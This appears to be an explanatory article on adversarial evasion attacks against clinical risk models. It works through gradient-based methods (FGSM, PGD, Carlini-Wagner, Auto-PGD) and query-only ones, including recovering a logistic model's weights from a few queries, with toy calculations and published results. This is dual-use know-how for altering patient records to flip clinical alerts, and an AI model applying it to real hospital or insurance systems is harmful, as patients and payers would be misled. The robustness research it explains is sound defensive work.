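# Gradient-based and query-only adversarial attacks on clinical prediction models

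## Clinical prediction models and what an attacker can see

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis or a risk score. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the data that makes the output wrong. Attackers have two main ways to find this change. Those who have the model's parameters can use its gradients to calculate which inputs to change and in which direction. Attackers without the parameters can submit records and use the resulting predictions to guide a search. Most of what researchers know about either method comes from images, and much less comes from the structured patient records used to calculate hospital risk scores.

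Clinicians have used prediction models for decades. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for prediction model studies, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX score for fractures are well-known examples, and researchers publish thousands of new models a year. In the United States, 71% of hospitals reported in 2024 that they used predictive models inside their electronic health record, up from 66% the year before. The most common use was predicting how inpatients would fare.

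### From a record to an action

Different clinical prediction models take different kinds of input. Laboratory values and vital signs are numbers on a continuous scale, a diagnosis code is either present or absent, and a scan is a grid of pixel brightnesses. Models for patient records often take standardised values, which the software calculates by subtracting the average across patients and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 then means 0.8 standard deviations above average, whether it describes a blood test or an age.

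A clinical prediction model usually outputs a probability, and someone has to pick a threshold for acting on it. If a patient's probability is above the threshold, a nurse gets an alert or a doctor orders another test. Otherwise, care goes on as before. Collins and colleagues ask developers to state whether their model returns probabilities or classes, and to justify any threshold.

A toy model makes this concrete. It estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate, from standardised lactate (a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen), creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail) and age. It first computes a weighted sum, the logit:

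z = 0.9 × lactate + 0.6 × creatinine + 0.5 × age − 1.0

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit z into a risk between 0 and 1. The threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of zero. For a patient with lactate 0.8, creatinine 0.5 and age 0.4, the logit is 0.72 + 0.30 + 0.20 − 1.0 = 0.22 and the risk is 0.555, so the model flags the patient as high risk. Suppose the patient does deteriorate, making the prediction correct.

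If the hospital had set its threshold at 0.6, the same patient would not have been flagged, with no change to the data. Conversely, an attack that lowers a predicted risk from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the class counts as a failure, even though a doctor who reads the number might well act differently.

### What counts as a successful attack

An evasion attack changes the input of an already trained model in order to cause a wrong output. (Poisoning, which tampers with the training data, is a separate problem.) Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of attacks on models that take rows and columns of data, give the usual definition. For a classifier f, an input x and its true label y, an adversarial example x′ has to satisfy

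‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make, and the subscript p determines how that change is measured. With p = ∞, no single value may move by more than ε; with p = 2, ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered records; with p = 0, it limits the number of fields that differ. With p = ∞ and a budget of 0.1, an attacker can set the toy patient's lactate anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. No change within that budget gets the patient below the threshold, but some changes within a budget of 0.2 do.

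For images a small budget has an obvious meaning, which is that nobody notices. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematization of research on the security of medical AI that they last revised in December 2026, attacked a model that answers questions about scans. They used a budget of 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale, too little for a person to see. Accuracy on X-ray questions fell from 70.0% to 16.7%. (The question in their illustration was what type of image this is, so the figure should not be read as a rate of missed diagnoses.)

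In a patient record, flipping one diagnosis code changes only one field, but any doctor who reads the chart would consider it a large change. An attack on records therefore also has to produce a valid record. Dyrmishi and colleagues group the requirements for validity into three kinds. Some fields, such as blood group or date of birth, must not change. Others can change only within their type and clinical range, so an age must remain a whole number and a yes/no field must remain yes or no. Fields that depend on each other, such as a total and its parts, must stay consistent. In the toy model, age is fixed, so the attacker can change only lactate and creatinine.

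Writing such rules for real data is laborious. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) wrote 247 for a system that chooses each question based on the answers so far, then predicts whether a person will die within four years. The data were 182,630 records from a US health survey. Some rules set bounds on single values, some preserve correlations between symptoms, and others are conditional, such as the rule that a pregnant person must be female and aged 15 to 50. When an altered record breaks a rule, Liu's procedure moves the offending value back into its permitted range. If that fails, it uses the nearest record that satisfies every rule. By this standard, 97.6% of the altered records were clinically plausible. The six attacks tested still had success rates between 33.08% and 64.70%.

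Some of these rules are medically doubtful. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude the real records of many people with hypertension. Another requires every diabetic to have a glucose level more than one standard deviation above average, although treatment aims to lower glucose. It also isn't clear what it means for one record to violate a correlation rule, since a correlation is a property of a group of patients. Rules that are stricter than real life probably make a model look safer than it is, because they forbid changes that no hospital would question, while rules that are too loose probably make it look less safe than it is.

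When the data change, the correct answer may change too. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, but the applicant may now deserve a rejection. Likewise, if the toy patient's lactate really fell, the patient would probably be less ill and a lower score would be fair. But editing the lactate value in the record doesn't change the patient's actual lactate, so the true label stays the same. The altered record may be identical to the honest record of a healthier person, and no one could tell them apart by inspecting that record alone.

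Two measures describe how well an attack works across a test set. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified cases that the attack turns into errors within its budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all cases that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 patients correctly and an attack turns 200 of those 800 into errors, the attack success rate is 200/800, or 25%, and robust accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%.

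The two figures don't add up to one because their denominators differ. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the success rate more loosely, over all the adversarial examples that an attack generates, and note that it complements robust accuracy only if the attacker starts from correctly classified inputs. Under this looser definition, the same attack could score 40%, because the 200 patients whom the model misclassified from the start would count as successes. A success rate means little without its denominator and the name of the attack. A robust accuracy of 60% means that the model still classified 60% of cases correctly under one attack method at one budget, and a better method might lower that figure.

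### Levels of access

Evasion requires some ability to alter the input and some knowledge of the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats these separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the person who can alter the input is often not the person who knows the model.

An attacker has the most knowledge in a white-box attack, where they know the model's parameters. In the toy model, these are three weights and an intercept. The attacker can use them to compute the input gradient, which lists how fast the model's loss (its measure of error) changes as each input value changes. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, but computing the gradient doesn't require it.

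A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and see predictions. How much the attacker learns depends on the form of the prediction. In a score-based attack, the model returns its probability. With the toy model, the attacker sees 0.555, lowers lactate by 0.1, sees 0.532, and knows that the direction is right. In a label-only attack, which Dyrmishi and colleagues call decision-based, the model returns only the final class. Both queries then come back as "high risk", and the attacker learns little.

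An attacker who cannot query the model can still train a substitute, or surrogate, on data from similar patients, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack. NIST calls such partial knowledge "gray-box". A common assumption is that the attacker has data distributed like the training data and knows how the developers turned raw records into model inputs. NIST considers the latter particularly important in health care.

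Real software can fall between these levels. Chang and colleagues treat access to explanations as a separate capability, and with a simple model it can be equivalent to having the parameters. Suppose a screen next to the toy model's score lists what each input contributed to the logit: lactate 0.72, creatinine 0.30, age 0.20. Anyone who also knows the standardised inputs (0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, respectively) can divide each contribution by its input to get all three weights.

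White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST studies it mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. Query-only attacks are more practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users. Research on tabular data also leans toward black-box attacks, a term Dyrmishi and colleagues use for query-only and transfer attacks together. Of the 61 attacks they reviewed, 32 were black-box, 23 were white-box and 6 were gray-box. None of the 53 papers behind those attacks focused on health care: 24 dealt with tabular data in general, 19 with cybersecurity, 5 with finance and 5 with other areas, such as access control and predicting clicks on advertisements.

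### Who has which access in health care

The company that built a model has its parameters. Among US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 80% got at least some of them from the developer of their electronic record system and half had built some themselves, so the parameters may be held by a vendor, a cloud host or the hospital's own data team. A clinician typically sees the score and can enter or amend the data behind it, but cannot see the weights. An insurer may run its own models on claims that others submit, or supply data to another organization's model. An outside criminal starts with no access but could gain full access by breaking into the systems that hold the model.

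What attackers might gain varies just as much. A patient who wants a hospital bed would want the toy model's score to go up, while an insurer that doesn't want to pay for close monitoring would want it to go down. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) mentions a fraudulent insurance claim that passes because a model scores the risk too low, and an altered scan that evades an automated screening flag. Chang and colleagues' scenarios include patients who fake a clean drug test, clinicians who bill for care that never took place, and criminals who use malware to disrupt hospital systems. A vendor has little to gain from errors in its own product, but a competitor might want to discredit it. In 2024, the US Department of Justice charged 193 people over more than $2.75 billion in false health care claims. Those cases involved ordinary fraud rather than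 evasion of a model, so they are mainly evidence of motive.

Chang and colleagues also asked 106 health care practitioners how feasible it would be for different people to obtain various capabilities on their own, from 1 (nearly impossible) to 7 (very feasible). These are the average ratings for the capabilities that bear on evasion:

| Possible attacker | Alter the model's input | Obtain its output | Obtain explanations | Reach its parameters or architecture |
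|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.40 | 4.93 | 3.90 | 1.96 |
| Health care practitioner | 4.58 | 5.65 | 5.09 | 3.25 |
| Health care organisation | 4.01 | 5.02 | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Health care researcher | 4.34 | 5.13 | 5.18 | 3.75 |
| Rival service provider | 3.56 | 4.44 | 4.09 | 3.52 |
| Cloud provider | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| Cybercriminal | 5.18 | 5.32 | 4.88 | 4.94 |

In every row, the output looks easier to get than the parameters. The gap is almost three points for patients and 2.4 for practitioners, but only 0.38 for cybercriminals and 0.06 for cloud providers. So the respondents seem to think that people in the clinic normally have query-only access, and that white-box access is limited to whoever hosts the system or breaks into it.

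These are opinions from people who work in health care, mostly not in security, and two of them look too low. The 1.96 for patients is reasonable for a proprietary model but wrong for a published one, because Collins and colleagues ask developers to provide the full model, as a formula, as code or through a programming interface, so that others can use and check it. Any patient who finds the article has white-box access if it prints the formula, but can only query the model if the developers offer just the interface. The 2.40 for altering inputs also seems too low for systems like the one that Liu attacked, whose input is a person's own answers, since patients can lie about smoking even though they can't edit a laboratory result.

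Respondents rated several scenarios as highly realistic: cloud providers improperly accessing patient data, outside organisations such as insurers manipulating predictions, rivals targeting a competitor's system, and criminals using malware. Only the manipulation of predictions is close to evasion; improper access is a privacy breach, and malware mostly causes outages. The concern respondents picked most often was that bad data make models inaccurate. Relatively few reported AI for prognosis where they work, which seems inconsistent with what hospitals report. Perhaps clinicians see a risk score as just another column in the patient's record, since 64.2% of respondents did report AI features there.

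Little of the research on adversarial attacks concerns clinical prediction models. Of the 109 works that Chang and colleagues catalogued, more than a third concern medical images and two concern disease risk prediction. One of those two covers models that predict susceptibility to cancer from molecular data. The other, MedAttacker (2022), is a black-box attack on risk prediction models. Chang and colleagues list two more attacks, on electronic health records, from 2018 and 2019, under a different heading, which brings the total to four.

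## How attacks use the model's gradients

An attacker who knows the toy model's weights can tell, without testing each change, that lowering lactate reduces the risk faster than lowering creatinine by the same amount. In a model with thousands of inputs and several layers, no single weight gives this information, so the attacker gets it from the input gradient. Gradient-based attacks differ mainly in how they use this gradient.

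### The gradient of a logistic model

The calculation starts from the loss. For a predicted risk p and a true label y, which is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The toy patient deteriorates, so y = 1 and the loss is −log 0.555 = 0.589. The attacker wants to raise the loss, because for this patient a higher loss means a lower predicted risk.

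An input affects the loss in three stages: it changes the logit z, the logit changes the risk, and the risk changes the loss. The chain rule multiplies the three rates of change:

∂L/∂xᵢ = (p − y) / [p(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) × wᵢ = (p − y) wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of input i. For the toy patient, p − y is −0.445, so the gradient is −0.401 for lactate, −0.267 for creatinine and −0.223 for age. All three are negative, so lowering any of these inputs raises the loss. An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the model's current class instead, since the aim is to change that class.

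The factor p − y is the same for every input, so it affects the size of the gradient but not the ranking of the inputs. It shrinks towards zero as a correct model becomes more confident, which is one way gradients fail.

### Backpropagation

In a neural network, the effect of an input depends on the patient. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Let Wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the logit. The gradient is then

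∂L/∂xᵢ = (p − y) × Σⱼ vⱼWⱼᵢ, summed over the units with a positive output.

The model can have different active units for two patients, and therefore different gradients. Even for one patient, the sum is valid only until a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off.

Backpropagation works the same way for any number of layers. The software runs the record forward through the network and stores each layer's output, then works backward from the loss, multiplying by each layer's rates of change. Developers use this procedure in training to decide how to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the inputs.

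One backward pass gives the rates of change for all inputs at once. Without it, an attacker would have to estimate them by changing each input slightly in turn, which takes 912 extra forward passes for a record of 912 values. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count one forward and one backward pass per step of their gradient attack.

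### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the input gradient, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. Each input with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

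With ε = 0.2, the toy patient's lactate goes from 0.8 to 0.6 and creatinine from 0.5 to 0.3. Age has to stay at 0.4. The new logit is 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.20 − 1.0 = −0.08 and the risk is 0.48, which is below the threshold, so nobody gets an alert. Each unit of ε lowers the logit by 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the smallest budget that works is just over 0.22/1.5, or about 0.147.

The attacker can ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries because this budget limits each input separately, so moving creatinine less would not allow lactate to move more. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget increases the model's loss more.

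They also used this case to explain why small changes can have large effects. If a model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attack moves the logit by εmn. In the toy model, with ε = 0.2, the shift is only 0.40, even with age included. With 100 inputs and an average weight size of 0.5, it would be 10, enough to lower a predicted risk from 99% to below 1%. Models with many inputs often have smaller weights, so the increase is usually smaller than this. Random errors of the same size move the logit much less, because some raise it and others lower it. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary measurement noise and still be easy to attack.

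A logistic regression model that distinguished images of handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. When an attack changed each pixel by up to ε = 0.25, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the error rate rose to 99%.

The method becomes unreliable when the loss curves within the budget, because the gradient is computed at the original record and its direction may change after a step of ε. On all ten digits, with the same budget, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images warong, while a neural network got 89.4% wrong. A network of the same kind trained on images altered in this way got 17.9% wrong. That network may have been harder to fool, or a single step may have become a poor way of finding its errors, and testing with a one-step attack can't show which.

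### Repeated steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))]

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits each input separately, projection clips each input to its allowed range. For example, with ε = 0.2, it raises a lactate value below 0.6 to 0.6. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from several such points and keep the best result.

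If a run on the toy patient starts at lactate 0.95 and creatinine 0.40, with α = 0.1, the first step lowers them to 0.85 and 0.30. The second step would take creatinine to 0.20, but the projection returns it to 0.30. After two more steps, lactate has also reached its limit of 0.60. The fast gradient sign method found this same record in one step. The two results must match for a logistic model because the signs of its gradient never change. In a neural network the signs can change between steps, and then the extra steps are worth the added computation.

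Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who made PGD a standard test in 2017, ran it from many random starts and found that the runs ended in similar local maxima of the loss. This supports the conclusion that restarting PGD gains little. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts that Madry's group went further and argued that PGD is the strongest attack possible using only first derivatives. Croce and Hein later got better results from the same derivatives by changing the step size and the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

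The projection can also enforce some of the rules for valid records. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the permitted set by the budget and any constraints a valid input must satisfy. For the toy patient, the projection would reset age to 0.4 after every step. Fixed fields and clinical ranges are easy to enforce this way. Whole numbers and fields that depend on each other are harder, because finding the nearest valid record may require a search. Researchers have built separate attacks for such data.

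Some reported results for PGD involve no fixed budget. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed used PGD on a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and accuracy fell from 82% to 0%. They let the attack continue until the model misclassified each image, so 0% was the only possible result. It shows that image changes that cause misclassification exist, but not how small they can be.

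PGD's main weakness is its fixed step size. With α = 0.001 and 100 steps from the original record, the toy patient's lactate moves only to 0.70 and creatinine only to 0.40. The risk is then 0.517 and the attack fails, although a record within the budget of 0.2 would have worked. With α = 0.4, every step moves each input to one edge of its range or the other, so the attack never tests the values in between.

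### Searching for the smallest change

An attacker can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest change that causes an error. The obstacle is that "the class must change" is an all-or-nothing condition, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a penalty. For straight-line distance and a model with two classes, the problem becomes

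minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(Z_correct − Z_wrong, −κ).

Here δ is the change to the record, and Z_correct and Z_wrong are the logits of the two classes. The function f is positive as long as the model prefers the correct class. The constant κ sets how decisively the wrong class has to win, and is usually zero. The attacker runs gradient descent on the whole expression:

δ ← δ − η · ∇[‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)]

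where η is the step size. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attacker has to search for it. The toy model has a single logit z, which plays the role of the difference between the two. With c = 0.2, the best trade-off lowers lactate by 0.09 and creatinine by 0.06. The risk is then 0.526, so the attack fails. Once c reaches about 0.38, the solution lies on the threshold itself, at lactate 0.631 and creatinine 0.387, and the slightest further change crosses it. The distance from the original record is 0.203, compared with 0.283 for the record that the fast gradient sign method found with ε = 0.2.

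Because f uses logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, its gradient doesn't shrink merely because the model is confident. This helped against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the networks were not robust even though the earlier attacks had failed.

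Trying several values of c takes more computing time because each value requires its own series of gradient steps. Gradient descent can also get stuck before it reaches the smallest possible change, so the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

Hospitals often act on risks well below 0.5, but the standard f treats a logit of zero, which corresponds to a risk of 0.5, as the boundary. At a threshold of 10%, the boundary is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so an attack on the toy model that stopped at zero would leave the patient flagged. Testers therefore need to subtract the threshold's logit from z, a simple correction that is easy to forget when using code written for images.

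### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, keeps the budget and the projection but adjusts the step size as it runs. In the usual case, where the budget limits each input separately, each iteration has two parts:

uₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + ηₖ · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ))]

xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + 0.75(uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)]

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size ηₖ. The second combines that step with the previous update, so that a single unusual gradient does not reverse the search direction.

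The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

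Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, compared with 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best. Changing the loss made more difference. Average robust accuracy fell to 49.46% when Auto-PGD used the gap between logits, as Carlini and Wagner had, and to 48.53% with a third loss, which divides that gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits.

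The benefit from changing the loss probably doesn't carry over to a yes/no clinical model. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the gap between the logits, so both losses have gradients with the same signs, unless the model is so confident that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The third loss can't be used because it needs a third logit. For most risk scores, then, Auto-PGD's advantage over plain PGD is its adjustable step size. Auto-PGD still depends on informative gradients, and where it did worse than plain PGD, the cause was mainly defences that mask them.

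### Choosing which measurements to change

These attacks typically change every pixel of an image a little. Changing every value in a patient record would require altering dozens of test results, so an attacker would rather change a few. The attacker can do this by penalising the sum of the absolute changes instead of the straight-line distance. For the toy patient, the attack with the smallest sum lowers lactate by 0.244 and leaves creatinine unchanged, whereas the earlier solution changed the two by a total of 0.282.

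Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used this penalty in one of the first attacks on patient records. They wanted to find the measurements where an error would matter most, so that staff could take extra care with them. They built 37,559 time series from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Each series had 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours, or 912 values in all. Their model predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. It was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.91. Of the patients it predicted would die, 41% did.

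The attack minimises the gap between the logits, as Carlini and Wagner's does, plus λ times the sum of the absolute changes. If D is the table of changes so far, each iteration takes a gradient step and then shrinks the result:

D ← S[D − α∇f], where S(d) = sign(d) · max(|d| − λ, 0)

The function S moves every change towards zero by λ and sets any change smaller than λ to zero. In the toy model, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.07, the first gradient step lowers lactate by 0.09 and creatinine by 0.06. After shrinking, lactate is down by 0.02 and creatinine is back where it started. Each later iteration has the same effect, so after 13 iterations lactate has fallen by 0.26 and the patient is below the threshold. The size of each gradient entry, which the fast gradient sign method ignores, determines which inputs change.

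Sun and colleagues ran the attack with several values of λ and chose the altered record that best balanced the number of changes against their size. For more than half of the patients whose survival the model correctly predicted, they could reverse the prediction by changing about 3% of the values, or 27 of the 912. The largest change was less than 15% of the measurement's range in the data, or less than 3 mmol/L if sodium ranged from 128 to 148 mmol/L. Turning a correct prediction of death into one of survival was harder. Most of the changes fell in the last few hours, which seems natural for a network that retains less information from earlier hours.

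They then scored each measurement by how often the attack changed it and by the largest change in any patient, adding up the results over the 48 hours. These were the top five in each direction:

| Rank | From survival to death | Score | From death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide pressure | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
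| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

Lactate ranks third in one direction and sixteenth in the other, so calling a measurement sensitive makes little sense without saying which error it would cause. The score is also hard to interpret because needing a large change raises it, even though that is a sign that the model is difficult to fool. One extreme patient can also raise the score. The higher scores for creatinine and sodium in the second direction may partly reflect how much harder it was to fool the model in that direction.

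Sun and colleagues did not strictly require the altered records to be valid, and many probably weren't. Blood pH, bicarbonate and carbon dioxide pressure are related by a chemical equation. With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, pH is 7.40. If carbon dioxide rises to 50 and bicarbonate stays the same, pH should be about 7.30, so a record with pH still at 7.40 is inconsistent. The attack could also change values that nobody had measured. Hospitals rarely repeat laboratory tests every hour, and the researchers filled the gaps with each patient's average. Editing a real test result would change that average, and with it all the values filled in from it, rather than the value for a single hour.

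In *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues tried to make altered records follow the distribution of real ones. They added a term to the attack that rewards a high value of a bell-shaped probability curve, centred on the altered record and evaluated at the original one. But the curve's height depends only on the distance between the two records, so the term is a second penalty on the size of the change. It contains no information about which combinations of values occur in patients.

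### Records made of codes and visits

Many clinical models take diagnosis codes instead of measurements. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe such a record as a sequence of visits, each with an unordered set of codes. Patients in their heart failure insurance data had an average of 39 visits with about four codes each, out of 8,692 different codes. A model can represent this as a table with a row for each visit and a column for each code, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The average patient's table has about 337,000 cells, of which only about 164 contain a 1.

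A small step along the gradient doesn't work on diagnosis records. With ε = 0.2, the fast gradient sign method would put 0.2 in many of the empty cells, but a patient can't have a fraction of a diagnosis, and rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original record. With ε above 0.5, rounding would flip every cell whose gradient pointed toward the other value, which could add more than a hundred thousand diagnoses to one patient's record.

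The gradient is still useful for ranking possible edits. A network can process fractional values even though no real record contains them, so backpropagation works as usual and gives a rate gⱼ for every cell j. The estimated effect of an edit on the loss is that rate times the size of the change:

- adding code j: gⱼ
- deleting code j: −gⱼ
- replacing code a with code b: g_b − g_a

One backward pass scores every possible edit. The attacker makes the highest-scoring edit that the rules allow and runs the model again. If the predicted class hasn't changed, the attacker calculates a new gradient and repeats. The budget here is the number of edits. Ye and colleagues count code changes and allow a code to be replaced only by another from the same clinical category.

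The estimates can be quite inaccurate, because going from 1 to 0 is a large step. Suppose a logistic model gives a patient a logit of 0.22, as it does for the toy patient, and one of the patient's diagnosis codes has a weight of 2.0. The gradient predicts that deleting the code will raise the loss by 0.89, but the actual increase is 1.35. The ranking of codes is still correct in a logistic model, since a larger drop in the logit always means a larger loss, but in a neural network the ranking can also be wrong, for example when two codes matter only in combination.

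Edits to a patient's record must also be consistent over time. Cheng, Azhir and colleagues (2026), who study "what if" questions about patients rather than attacks, object to methods that treat the fields of a record as independent and all changeable at once. They hold chronic diagnoses fixed but let laboratory values change and affect what happens later. An attacker could delete diabetes from one visit, but if the visits before and after still list it, the gap is easy to notice. The gradient doesn't reflect this constraint, so the attack has to check for it separately.

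*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, an early attack on records of this kind, designed to make as few changes as possible and to avoid detection. It combines a saliency map, which scores each entry by its influence on the output, with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each visit and code contributes to the prediction. The attention weights probably matter for detection because some models present them as an explanation, and a clinician who reads it will look first at the entries with the highest weights. According to Wang and colleagues, LAVA works only on yes/no inputs, so it would have needed modification to attack the intensive-care measurements in Sun and colleagues' study.

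In the original experiments, LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This area measures how well a model picks out the patients who have a condition. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks patients at random scores roughly the proportion who have the condition. Watson and Al Moubayed later quoted the two numbers as accuracies of 50% and 8%, but accuracy is a different measure. They also ran LAVA against RETAIN, an attention-based network for patient records. RETAIN's accuracy fell from 81% to 43% in predicting death in MIMIC-III, and from 73% to 44% in predicting high blood pressure in a Chinese data set.

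LAVA did much less damage to RETAIN when Ye and colleagues ran it on insurance claims. It turned 12.34% of the test cases into errors for heart failure, 10.85% for kidney disease and 11.39% for dementia. These are shares of all test cases, so the attack success rate as defined earlier would be somewhat higher. For heart failure, it would be 15.4% if RETAIN had classified 80% of the cases correctly. By comparison, Watson and Al Moubayed found a loss of 38 percentage points in MIMIC-III. Ye and colleagues allowed at most five code changes, spread over no more than 20 visits, in records that averaged more than 160 codes, and this tight limit probably explains part of the gap.

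## How attacks work with predictions alone

An attacker who doesn't have the model's parameters has to get information by querying the model. The number of queries needed depends on how many inputs the record has, whether the software reports a score, and how precisely it reports it.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct substitute for backpropagation is the central difference. For each input, the attacker submits the record once with that input raised by a small step h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs:

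gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the model's output and eᵢ is a change of one unit in input i alone. For the toy patient, with h = 0.1, the risk is 0.5769 at a lactate of 0.9 and 0.5325 at a lactate of 0.7, so the slope is 0.222. For creatinine it is 0.148. These are slopes of the risk, not of the loss, but they have the same ratio as the weights, 0.9 to 0.6. Age can't change, so the attacker doesn't test it.

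Estimating the two slopes takes four queries. Both slopes are positive, so the attacker lowers both values by the full budget of 0.2, and a fifth query returns a risk of 0.48. The fast gradient sign method found the same altered record with full access to the model.

In general, one gradient costs 2d queries for d changeable inputs:

| Input | Changeable values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 100 steps |
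|---|---|---|---|
| Toy patient | 2 | 4 | 400 |
| Record with 30 fields | 30 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Sun and colleagues' intensive-care record | 912 | 1,824 | 182,400 |
| Colour image of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 301,056 | 30,105,600 |

An attacker who has the parameters needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes in every row, so not having them is a much smaller handicap on a short record than on an image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions a commercial image service that accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 100 steps would take just over three minutes for the 30-field record and more than 11 days for the image. Someone who has to type each record into a form might manage 60 queries in an afternoon, but not the 6,000 needed for 100 steps.

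A logistic model is easier still. From an exact probability p, the attacker can calculate the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and each logit gives one linear equation in the weights and intercept. The toy model has three weights and an intercept, so four suitable queries reveal all four values and give the attacker white-box access. A logistic model with 30 fields would take 31 queries.

*ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that applies central differences to image classifiers. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and not its derivatives. The attack minimises the same kind of expression as Carlini and Wagner's, but with the logarithms of the predicted probabilities in place of the logits. When a network is very confident, one probability is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, and taking logarithms makes the small differences among them visible. (With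 two classes, the difference between the log probabilities is exactly the logit.)

For large images, estimating even one full gradient took too many queries, so the attack estimated slopes for 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updated only those. It also searched for changes on a coarse 32 × 32 grid and enlarged the result to fit the image. Against a network with 268,203 inputs, 1,500 iterations used 384,000 queries per image and succeeded on 88.9% of images. The white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large. On small images of handwritten digits, both attacks succeeded every time and the changes were almost the same size. In a harder test, making the network classify a bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

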